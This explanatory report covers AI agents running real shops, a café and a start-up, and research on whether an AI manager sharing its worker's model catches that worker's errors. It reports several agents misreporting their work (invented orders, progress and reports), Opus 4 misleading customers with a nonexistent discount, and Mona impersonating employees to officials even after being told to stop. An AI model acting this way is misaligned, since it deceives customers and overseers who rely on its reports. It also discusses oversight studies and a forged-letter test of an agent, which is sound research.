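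AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* includes an account of the contest written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. Sonnet 4.5 gives day 105 as the final day but dates one of the main events to day 109. It also writes that Opus 4 made its first sale "hours" after publishing its first product, although the timestamps in the account are at most 75 minutes apart. The broad outline is probably right, but the details and counts would need checking against the original logs.

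According to this account, Opus 4 won with 40 orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 8, helped by T-shirts discounted to $14.99, and o3 had none. Gemini reportedly had such severe technical problems that it never listed a product, but a claim that sweeping especially needs checking. The contest was about profit, and orders are only a rough guide to profit because an agent that discounts heavily can sell a lot and earn little. Still, Opus 4's lead was large enough that it would have won unless its margins were far thinner than Sonnet's.

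Visitors to the chat fed the agents invented market news, claiming that squirrel merchandise was up 225 percent, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35 percent and that goldfish had surged by 9,872 percent. Gemini switched to squirrel designs and then to bears, citing the figures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an "AI Village Squirrel Squad" shirt. Agents from two companies fell for the false news, so this credulity is not limited to Claude, and having several different models in the chat did not stop the news from spreading.

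The agents were poor at competing with each other. They had built up shared folders and troubleshooting guides, and they kept helping each other with technical problems after Adam had told them that they were competing. On day 93 they had to be told again that each agent was competing on its own, with no money for advertising. Even after that, AI Digest's account describes nothing like a cartel or a threat.

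Opus 4 misled its customers. It published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without verifying an email address, and some of them advertised a mysterious discount of 38.5 percent. o3 went through Opus 4's checkout, found that the discount did not exist, and published an article saying so. Opus 4 then presented o3's article as part of the mystery.

Opus 4 also took on a persona when a user suggested that it act as a dark overlord. For days it wrote messages about the rise of its empire, until Adam asked it to stop. The idea for Cash's talk of empire had also come from a person. AI Digest reported no attempt by Opus 4 to gain power over the organisers.

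### One balance or several

The Arena agents had separate balances and came into conflict, while Cash and Claudius shared a balance and did not. The difference in rewards is probably part of the reason, since separate balances make both deals and betrayals profitable, as in the invented cola example. But the experiments also used different models, which seem to matter at least as much.

In one of the simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cash and Claudius later ran on, refused to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains", according to Andon Labs. So Cash and Claudius might have stayed on good terms even with separate balances, at least on that model. The Village's 2025 agents had separate scores and still helped each other. The most aggressive sellers, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Opus 5, all date from 2026, and Opus 5.5 then stopped forming cartels under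 the same kind of reward. A proper test would run copies of one model at one location, first with a shared balance and then with separate ones.

Refunds tripled in Anthropic's shop under Cash, whereas Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games, according to TechRepublic, or about $1.42 per simulated year. The shop's customers were colleagues who could argue for days in Slack, while the Arena's customers were simulated, and Opus 5 evidently found them easier to refuse. A company that chose a shopkeeper for its Vending-Bench score could end up with one that never gives away products but also withholds refunds it owes.

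In the Village, o3 checked Opus 4's discount claim better than Cash is known to have checked anything. o3 had a reason to doubt Opus 4 because they were rivals, and it tried the discount at the checkout instead of asking Opus 4 about it. Cash usually relied on what Claudius told it. But o3 had no authority over Opus 4's shop, so it could only publish what it found, and Opus 4 did not withdraw the claim.

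## Did later businesses run by AI managers repeat the pattern?

Later businesses run by AI managers repeated much of the pattern. The managers forgot their own rules, reported things that had not happened and let problems continue. However, a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café had human staff, who could see when an order or a schedule made no sense. At HurumoAI, a start-up where AI agents filled almost every post, the human founder had to spot such mistakes.

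### Andon Market and its manager, Luna

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an upscale shopping district of San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna paid its two shop assistants $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance, and wrote their handbook, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish summary of a New York Times report. Luna sends them instructions on Slack, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

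Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for reasoning and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for its voice, according to The Rundown AI's *What happens when AI runs a retail store*. Luna also sees the shop through screenshots from security cameras, so it doesn't rely only on what it is told, whereas Seymour Cash depended mostly on Claudius's reports.

Luna botched the staff schedule for the opening weekend and at first assigned too few people to the busiest times, which it corrected after talking to the staff. Then visitors found the shop shut at weekends. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna, when asked, said it had decided to close at weekends in the early phase to give the team a break. But in its scheduling tool, it had assigned people to work those days. Luna had lost track of the tool and started keeping the schedule in text files, which became a mess. Backlund thinks it more or less drifted into closing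 after conversations with the employees and then came up with a nice explanation. In 2025, Claudius had similarly explained its claim to be human by citing a meeting that never took place.

Luna also made odd purchases. It kept ordering candles, in every size and scent, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, but the covers ended up on sale in the shop. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna, who would praise their choice and tell them the price, such as $28 for a mug. Luna also picked Afghanistan from the country menu by mistake while looking for a painter on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs.

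Luna also made false statements about its own work. It claimed to have ordered tea, which the shop does not sell, according to Resident's *when ai runs a store and reality rewrites the rules* (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry that a language model wrote from news reports, adds that Luna made a false claim about signing the lease. The word "lies" may be too strong, because the entry gives no evidence that Luna knew the claims were false. If Luna made some of these claims aloud, they may have come from the Google model that speaks for it, which would have had to fill gaps quickly in a live conversation.

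Luna did not always mention in job interviews that it was an AI. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see its face because its camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee for the first time. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. For months it warned the worker about the lateness and arranged extra training, but it took no action under the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed the recommendation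 and carried it out.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He attributed the delay to a persistent weakness of AI agents, which often fail to act until prompted, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Eagerness to please could also explain the delay, since Luna repeatedly chose the kinder option, much as Cash did with Claudius's customers. Forgetting the policy explains the missing deadline, but not why months of warnings led to no action.

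It is also debatable how far the dismissal was Luna's decision. Andon Labs had sent Luna back to the attendance rules and asked in the same message whether a persistently late worker was still a good fit, so Luna could infer which answer the company expected. Petersson said Andon Labs would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but considered the firing warranted. However, the company had already intervened by raising the matter, and Luna might not have acted on the lateness without that message.

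In the archived blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna writes that it makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs, when it is stuck. The company also helped with permits and other difficult tasks, and people sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Luna still chose the stock, hired the staff and set the prices. But it did not always recognise when it was stuck, as happened with the late worker.

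### Sales against spending

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it in April. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life.

That estimate looks too low if it refers to sales. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, and one assistant working an eight-hour shift at $23 an hour adds $184. That leaves $66 of the $500 to pay for the goods sold. If goods cost the shop half their selling price, it would need sales of about $870 a day to cover rent and wages. The $500 makes more sense as profit on the goods before rent and wages, but even then it leaves little for electricity, replacement stock or mistakes.

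Luna also predicted that it would turn a profit in three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In mid-August, more than four months after the opening, Stan wrote that the shop had made sales but no profit. Rent over the whole lease is $270,000, nearly three times Luna's starting money, so the shop will need much higher sales or more money from Andon Labs.

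These losses don't prove that Luna is a worse shopkeeper than a person. New shops often lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar boutique on the same street with a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs also has reasons to keep the shop open that an ordinary owner would not have. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company, and concedes that his own coverage helps with that. Luna acknowledges in its post that some customers come because they are curious about the AI, so part of the shop's sales comes from its fame rather than its choice of products.

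### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in the spring of 2026. Petersson told Latent Space that the permits took about two weeks, compared with four months in San Francisco. An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, runs the café, according to *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah. Mona applied for the permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people after interviewing them by phone. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

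Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that both the café and the shop have sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, which work under the lead agent. At the café, the lead agent did the hiring itself. Little else about the division of work is public. For example, there is no public information on which models run the sub-agents or whether the lead agent approves each order or only sets the targets.

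That makes Mona's mistakes hard to trace to any one agent. In the café's first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this from Andon Labs' own account, which attributes the order only to "Mona". The error was shared if a purchasing sub-agent chose the eggs and the lead agent let the order through. If the lead agent chose them, the sub-agent should have checked the list of kitchen equipment and stopped the order.

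Mona bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the café opened, and they rotted. To prevent more spoilage, Mona later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes, which keep longer but don't suit the café's menu of fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest purchases. These included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Grzelczak, who told Euronews (2026) that he made the shelf as a present for Mona, also listed ten litres of oil and nine litres of coconut milk.

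Mona's dealings with officials were more serious. It sent the police a sketch of the street outside, though it had never seen the street, and the police sent it back, according to Willison. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human name. After someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name.

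Mona may have taken the correction too narrowly, as a ban on using one person's name, or may no longer have had access to it. In 2025, Claudius had similarly announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days. Either way, email software that allowed only Mona's own name as the sender and checked each signature against a list of staff would have been safer than a reminder.

By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah. These figures don't show whether it was losing money on an ordinary day, because a café buys its equipment and first stock before it sells much. Andon Labs says it set up the café as a controlled way to find out how AI managers fail, not as a commercial venture.

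### Could people do better?

At a conference in June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better with the vending machine at Anthropic. He was not talking about Andon Market, which lost money. He said the vending machine had become a bit boring after six months because it was doing so well, and called it one of the company's better businesses. The shop and café were messier, he said, because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. He guessed that AI could take over a vending company now, and something like Walmart in about two years.

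The claim is hard to test even for the vending machine. The public has no later accounts for the machine, and its agents had been improved for a long time by the standards of this field, with new models, new tools and constant attention from their makers. Andon Labs' published comparison of people and agents at running a business also relies on the one person who tried the original Vending-Bench simulation.

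Petersson also says these businesses have no human decision-makers. The firing doesn't fit that description well, because people at Andon Labs raised the problem, reviewed the answer and dismissed the worker.

A small test with Fortune's journalists gave mixed evidence of how much the agents have improved. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for the conference and tried to break it. One used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, and it also refused requests for firearms and edible insects. Cash had accepted forged board papers in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, but those papers took away its authority and came after reporters had spent weeks learning how to pressure it.

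It did worse at the job itself. With dozens of requests open at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases in its notes that it hadn't made. It rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. A manager agent that relied on those notes would have believed that the items had already been bought.

### HurumoAI, where the staff were agents too

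The journalist Evan Ratliff had already founded a company with far fewer people, HurumoAI. He gave its executive posts and most of its other jobs to AI agents, as he described in WIRED in November 2025 and in his podcast Shell Game. The agents had names and job titles, used email and phone calls, and answered to Ratliff. It isn't clear which model ran each agent, so we can't tell from HurumoAI whether a manager and a worker on the same model shared mistakes.

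Ratliff's agents invented progress reports. The one in charge of technology phoned him about user testing and product improvements that had never happened. In a shop with human staff, an empty shelf would soon show that such a report was false. At a software start-up, Ratliff had to check for the work himself, because the other agents could check it no better than the one making the claim.

The staff chats also caused trouble. After Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents kept planning it among themselves until they had used up the credit that paid for their messages. Cash and Claudius had similarly kept messaging each other overnight. Ratliff's agents had a practical subject and didn't use grand language, but again each message called for a reply, and no agent had a reason to stop.

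### What human workers could correct

| Business | Manager and model | Who worked under it | What went wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Luna, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Gemini model for speech | Sub-agents on models not known; two shop assistants | Weekend closures, too many candles, a forgotten attendance policy | Visitors, staff and Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Mona, on Gemini | Sub-agents on models not known; two baristas | Eggs without a stove, rotten tomatoes, emails under false names | Baristas for the eggs; probably Andon Labs for the emails |
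| HurumoAI | AI executives, models not known | AI employees, models not known | Invented progress, endless chat | Ratliff |

No published account of these businesses seems to describe a lead agent correcting a sub-agent, or a sub-agent objecting to its lead. Such exchanges may still have happened. If the lead agent had reduced an oversized egg order from Mona's purchasing agent, for example, outsiders would not have heard about it. But any checks between the agents failed to stop the purchases of the eggs, gloves and canned tomatoes.

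The baristas caught the egg problem because they could see the kitchen. An agent has only a description of the kitchen, if it has one, and a second agent that reads the same description has nothing to add. The baristas also hadn't spent the morning discussing why eggs would suit the menu. When Mona proposed using the oven, they kept objecting, with good reason, because they would have been standing next to the oven.

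The baristas could see Mona's mistakes but couldn't prevent them, because they only found out about the orders when the boxes arrived. They put the goods on a shelf and laughed about them. Requiring one barista's agreement for orders above a certain size would have saved the café more money. The staff in San Francisco had more influence, and Luna changed its weekend staffing after they spoke to it.

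Human workers also have interests of their own, which two copies of a model working for one business may lack. Mona messaged the baristas outside working hours, and Grzelczak said the pay was good but was less happy about his right to disconnect from work. An AI manager has no time off itself and, if trained mostly as an assistant, may not consider that its workers do. Petersson said the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. He told Latent Space that one purpose of these experiments is to record what makes an AI a bad employer before many people work for one.

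Those interests also affect what employees tell the manager. The baristas had reason to complain about 120 eggs they would have to store. A worker who is late for three shifts in four has no reason to remind the manager of its attendance policy, and an employee who would like Saturdays off may not argue when the manager forgets that the shop is supposed to open.

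## Did the manager fail because it was the same model as the worker?

Sharing a model with Claudius probably made Seymour Cash a worse manager, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and we can't tell from the shop how much it mattered. In a short aside in its second post on the shop, Anthropic attributed the two agents' common blind spots to the shared model. In the same post, it attributed many of the agents' problems to training models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If the problem was specific to one model, using another company's model as the manager would fix it, but if it came from the way most developers train assistants, the replacement would probably be just as lenient.

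### Four possible causes

The copies had the same weights, so Cash was likely to overlook whatever Claudius overlooked. The onion contract fits this explanation best, because Cash researched suppliers and wrote the terms itself but still saw no problem with the deal.

Cash and Claudius also had much the same information, since Cash mostly relied on what Claudius told it. Any other model in Cash's place would have read the same one-sided account.

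Their instructions were similar too. Both agents had orders to make money for the same business. Cash also had targets and a minimum margin, but Anthropic has published no instruction for it to ask for evidence or to examine a proposal differently from how Claudius had.

Finally, the manager and the worker were both trained to be helpful, as most commercial models are. A manager from another company would also have tended to be helpful, despite its different weights.

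Andon Labs offers the best evidence from real shops that sharing a model wasn't the only cause. It was running six models when it wrote that all of its agents were very sycophantic, and the three named in its examples came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one example, Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't guarantee the link was real, decided that this was fine, and sent the link with an invented summary that mentioned repaired cabinet hinges. A chief executive with that habit might have agreed too readily with Claudius even if it had run on a different model.

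But Andon Labs did not measure how sycophantic each of the six models was, so some may have been much firmer than others. It was also describing how agents treated customers, and an agent that gives in to customers might still be strict with an employee.

### The cost of a shared blind spot

A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the worker can miss more of the worker's errors than an independent reviewer, even if the two reviewers are equally good overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. An independent reviewer that misses 10 percent of the errors lets 10 through, or 1 percent of all decisions. A reviewer with the worker's blind spot that misses 60 percent lets 60 through, or 6 percent.

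Cash approved about eight of every nine requests for leniency. If every request had been a bad idea, Cash would have missed 89 percent of the errors. But some customers probably deserved a refund, so the true share of errors it missed could be higher or lower, depending on which requests it refused.

Even a very high miss rate wouldn't prove that Cash shared a blind spot with Claudius, because a manager that says yes to everyone would also have a high miss rate. To tell the two apart, someone would have to give the same manager work from several models and see whether it was more lenient with its own copy.

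### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. They started from an older one, error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. If the models' accuracies are a and b, chance agreement equals ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

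If a worker and a reviewer each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they are instead both wrong on six, as in the example of the shared blind spot, they are both right on 86, and observed agreement is 0.92. That makes k (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A k of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a k of 1 means they are always right and wrong on the same questions.

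Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only the option it rates most likely. To get the observed agreement, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the sums over all questions. When every question has n options, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1), where p and q are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct answer.

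In the same example, suppose each question has four options and both models put all their probability on one answer. Suppose also that they choose the same wrong answer on four of the six questions they both get wrong. Observed agreement then falls to 0.90, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, and CAPA is about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges consistently gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. After allowing for accuracy, they still found correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65, depending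 on the judge.

A further analysis of 130 models found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes the more capable they are. Replacing Cash with another company's best model might therefore give the shop a less independent manager than expected.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so about 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give a third. Having the same developer raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points there, and by nearly 7 points on a second leaderboard with 349 models.

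Reviewer models from two different companies may still make the same mistakes. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

In their most shop-like test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again strongly correlated, but not clearly more so among models from the same company.

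Both studies compared different models, not two copies of one model with different jobs. Both also relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, which have a correct answer and don't involve a customer pressing for a different one.

### Are models easier on their own work?

*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of shared weights. It had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged the same wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context, with the same prompt and no sign of which model had written them. Even after accounting for some judges being more lenient and some wrong answers being more believable, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when it had produced that answer itself.

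Every judge there had the same instructions and information, so neither can explain the difference. The result is good evidence that shared weights do some harm, but it does not show how much they did in the shop, where the question was usually whether to be generous and the answer depended on more than facts.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as checkers of their own solutions, solutions from their own model family and solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong ones from other families. For the strongest reasoning models, checking their own work brought almost no benefit, and checking another family's work brought the most.

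Claude Sonnet 4, the model Cash ran on in the summer of 2025, seems to have been a lenient grader in general. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step, and Sonnet 4 labelled the great majority of steps correct, whichever model had written them. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better checkers, although Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

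If Sonnet 4 was as uncritical about discounts as about proofs, a GPT-5 chief executive would have helped the shop mainly because it is a better checker. Anthropic could then have got the same improvement by putting a stronger Claude model above Claudius, or by waiting for one. Better results with a different model as manager would not, by themselves, show that shared weights had caused the problem.

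### Fresh copies and different models

A copy can sometimes catch a mistake that the original agent misses. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in a model's own earlier text or in a user's message. Fourteen open models that don't reason at length before answering often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own text. Tsui calls this a blind spot and measures it as one minus the success rate on the model's own error divided by the success rate on the user's. It averaged 64.5 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4 percent, so for every 100 errors the model could fix in a user's message, it fixed about 59 in its own text.

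Cash read Claudius's proposals as incoming messages, so it was in the better of these two positions. But Tsui planted those errors. When he showed models mistakes that they had made naturally and failed to correct, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, even when the mistakes were presented as someone else's. The models probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a second copy would also lack.

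A cue can also help a model correct its mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models often had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it. The onion contract may have been a similar case. The Onion Futures Act is well-known legal trivia and was probably in Claude Sonnet 4's training data. Cash cancelled the contract as soon as an employee mentioned the law. An instruction to ask whether each new kind of contract was legal might have prompted the same model to recall the law.

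In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a copy reviews work better if it hasn't seen the conversation that produced it. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model look for them. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its complaints that are justified. A copy in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, though it found only about 27 percent of the errors. A single review in the original session scored 27.1, too close to call either one better, and a second review in that session scored 21.7.

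Cash was a separate copy, but it spent hours talking with Claudius and saw Claudius's reasons along with its requests, so its context did not stay fresh. Song also describes a small pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions. The pilot produced only sycophantic confirmation, which is close to what Backlund described in the shop.

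A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. One review by a fresh copy of the original model and one by a different model together found about 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7 percent), while two reviews by fresh copies found about 64 (42.7 percent). Two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a strong reviewer rather than a different model. Google's small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a copy of the original model.

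Song wrote both of his studies alone. He could not verify many of the records for the Claude reviews because they lack the model's raw output, and he withdrew some of his stronger early claims after discovering this. He kept the comparison between fresh and repeated reviews, but another team should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

### Do teams of agents beat one agent?

Cash was a second agent as well as a second copy of the model, and adding agents can itself make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using tasks such as financial analysis, office work and planning. Team results ranged from 80.8 percent better than a single agent to 70 percent worse. Teams multiplied errors by 17.2 when agents worked separately and unchecked, but by 4.4 when a central agent checked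 the work before combining it. Teams therefore did much better with a manager than without one, but on many tasks a single agent did better still.

None of those tasks involved a customer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) used about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another language model played the customers, who gave information bit by bit and sometimes asked for things the company's policy forbade. Each team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to read and change the company's records, and one to advise on policy, all running on the same model.

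The teams did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the main technical checks, and they tied in the other. Their success rate was about 28 points lower on average. In 1,950 conversations each, the teams made 43 improper changes to the records and the single agents made 55, a difference small enough to be chance. The teams used up their allowance of text before finishing in about a third of their conversations, and they failed to take a needed action more than twice as often as the single agents.

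A small OpenAI model handling airline cases made half as many wrongful changes when it worked in a team, 14 instead of 28, but it ran out of budget or failed to act in 35 more conversations. Something similar happened under Cash, when discounts fell and refunds rose.

The study is still a poor test of a chief executive. Unlike Cash, its policy adviser couldn't veto anything. Yang and Shi designed a version with a veto but have not tested it. Their planning agents also never saw descriptions of the record-keeping agents' tools, and only a quarter of the changes the planners ordered went through exactly as written. Single agents made wrongful changes in fewer than 3 percent of conversations, so a reviewer had much less to catch than Cash did with Claudius.

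A reviewer that works from the customer's own words may do better. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues, who added such a reviewer to agents handling the same kind of airline cases. It raised the share of tasks that the agents completed four times out of four by 6 to 12 percentage points. Cash mostly heard from Claudius rather than from customers. The result suggests that better information would have helped the manager, whichever model it ran on.

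### The experiment nobody has run

An experiment could separate the four causes by changing the manager's model, information and instructions one at a time and keeping the rest of the shop the same. The table shows one way to do this.

| Version | Manager's model | What the manager reads | Manager's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manager | None | Nothing | None |
| As in Project Vend | Same as the worker's | The worker's messages | Targets and the power to refuse |
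| New model | Another company's, about as good at checking | The worker's messages | Targets and the power to refuse |
| New information | Same as the worker's | The customer's messages and the shop's records | Targets and the power to refuse |
| New instructions | Same as the worker's | The worker's messages | The same, plus a fixed list of checks |

Every version of the manager should judge the same saved requests, so that none gets easier customers. The requests should include deserved refunds as well as bad ideas, because a manager that refuses everything would stop every bad deal but also drive away customers. Each manager should get one score for the bad requests it stops and another for the good requests it allows.

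The "new model" version alone would not resolve the difficulty with GPT-5.4 in Song's study, so the researchers should also change the worker. If a Claude manager is easy on a Claude worker and strict with a GPT worker, and a GPT manager does the reverse, shared weights are the cause. If the Claude manager is easy on both workers, it is just a lenient manager.

The effect of training to be helpful is harder to isolate, because nearly every model that could do the job has had some of that training. Anthropic suggested in June 2025 that developers might one day train models to run businesses by rewarding sound decisions. A manager trained that way from the worker's model would keep most of the worker's knowledge but lose some of its eagerness to please. If it did much better than an ordinary copy of the worker, the helpful training would be the more likely cause of the original manager's failure.

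The test need not be large. If one manager missed 60 percent of bad requests and another missed 40 percent, about 95 bad requests for each would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, provided the requests were unrelated to one another. Cash ruled on more than 900 requests in the real shop.

Saved requests can't show how a manager changes over time, though, and by Backlund's account Cash started out strict and softened as Claudius kept arguing. The most informative versions would therefore also run live for several simulated weeks, with a worker that can argue back and customers who can plead. Researchers should use at least two models to play the customers, so that a manager doesn't look firm merely because its customers give up easily. When Yang and Shi changed the customer model, the team's lead in the one tied combination rose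 from about 3 points to 10, though that shift could be chance.
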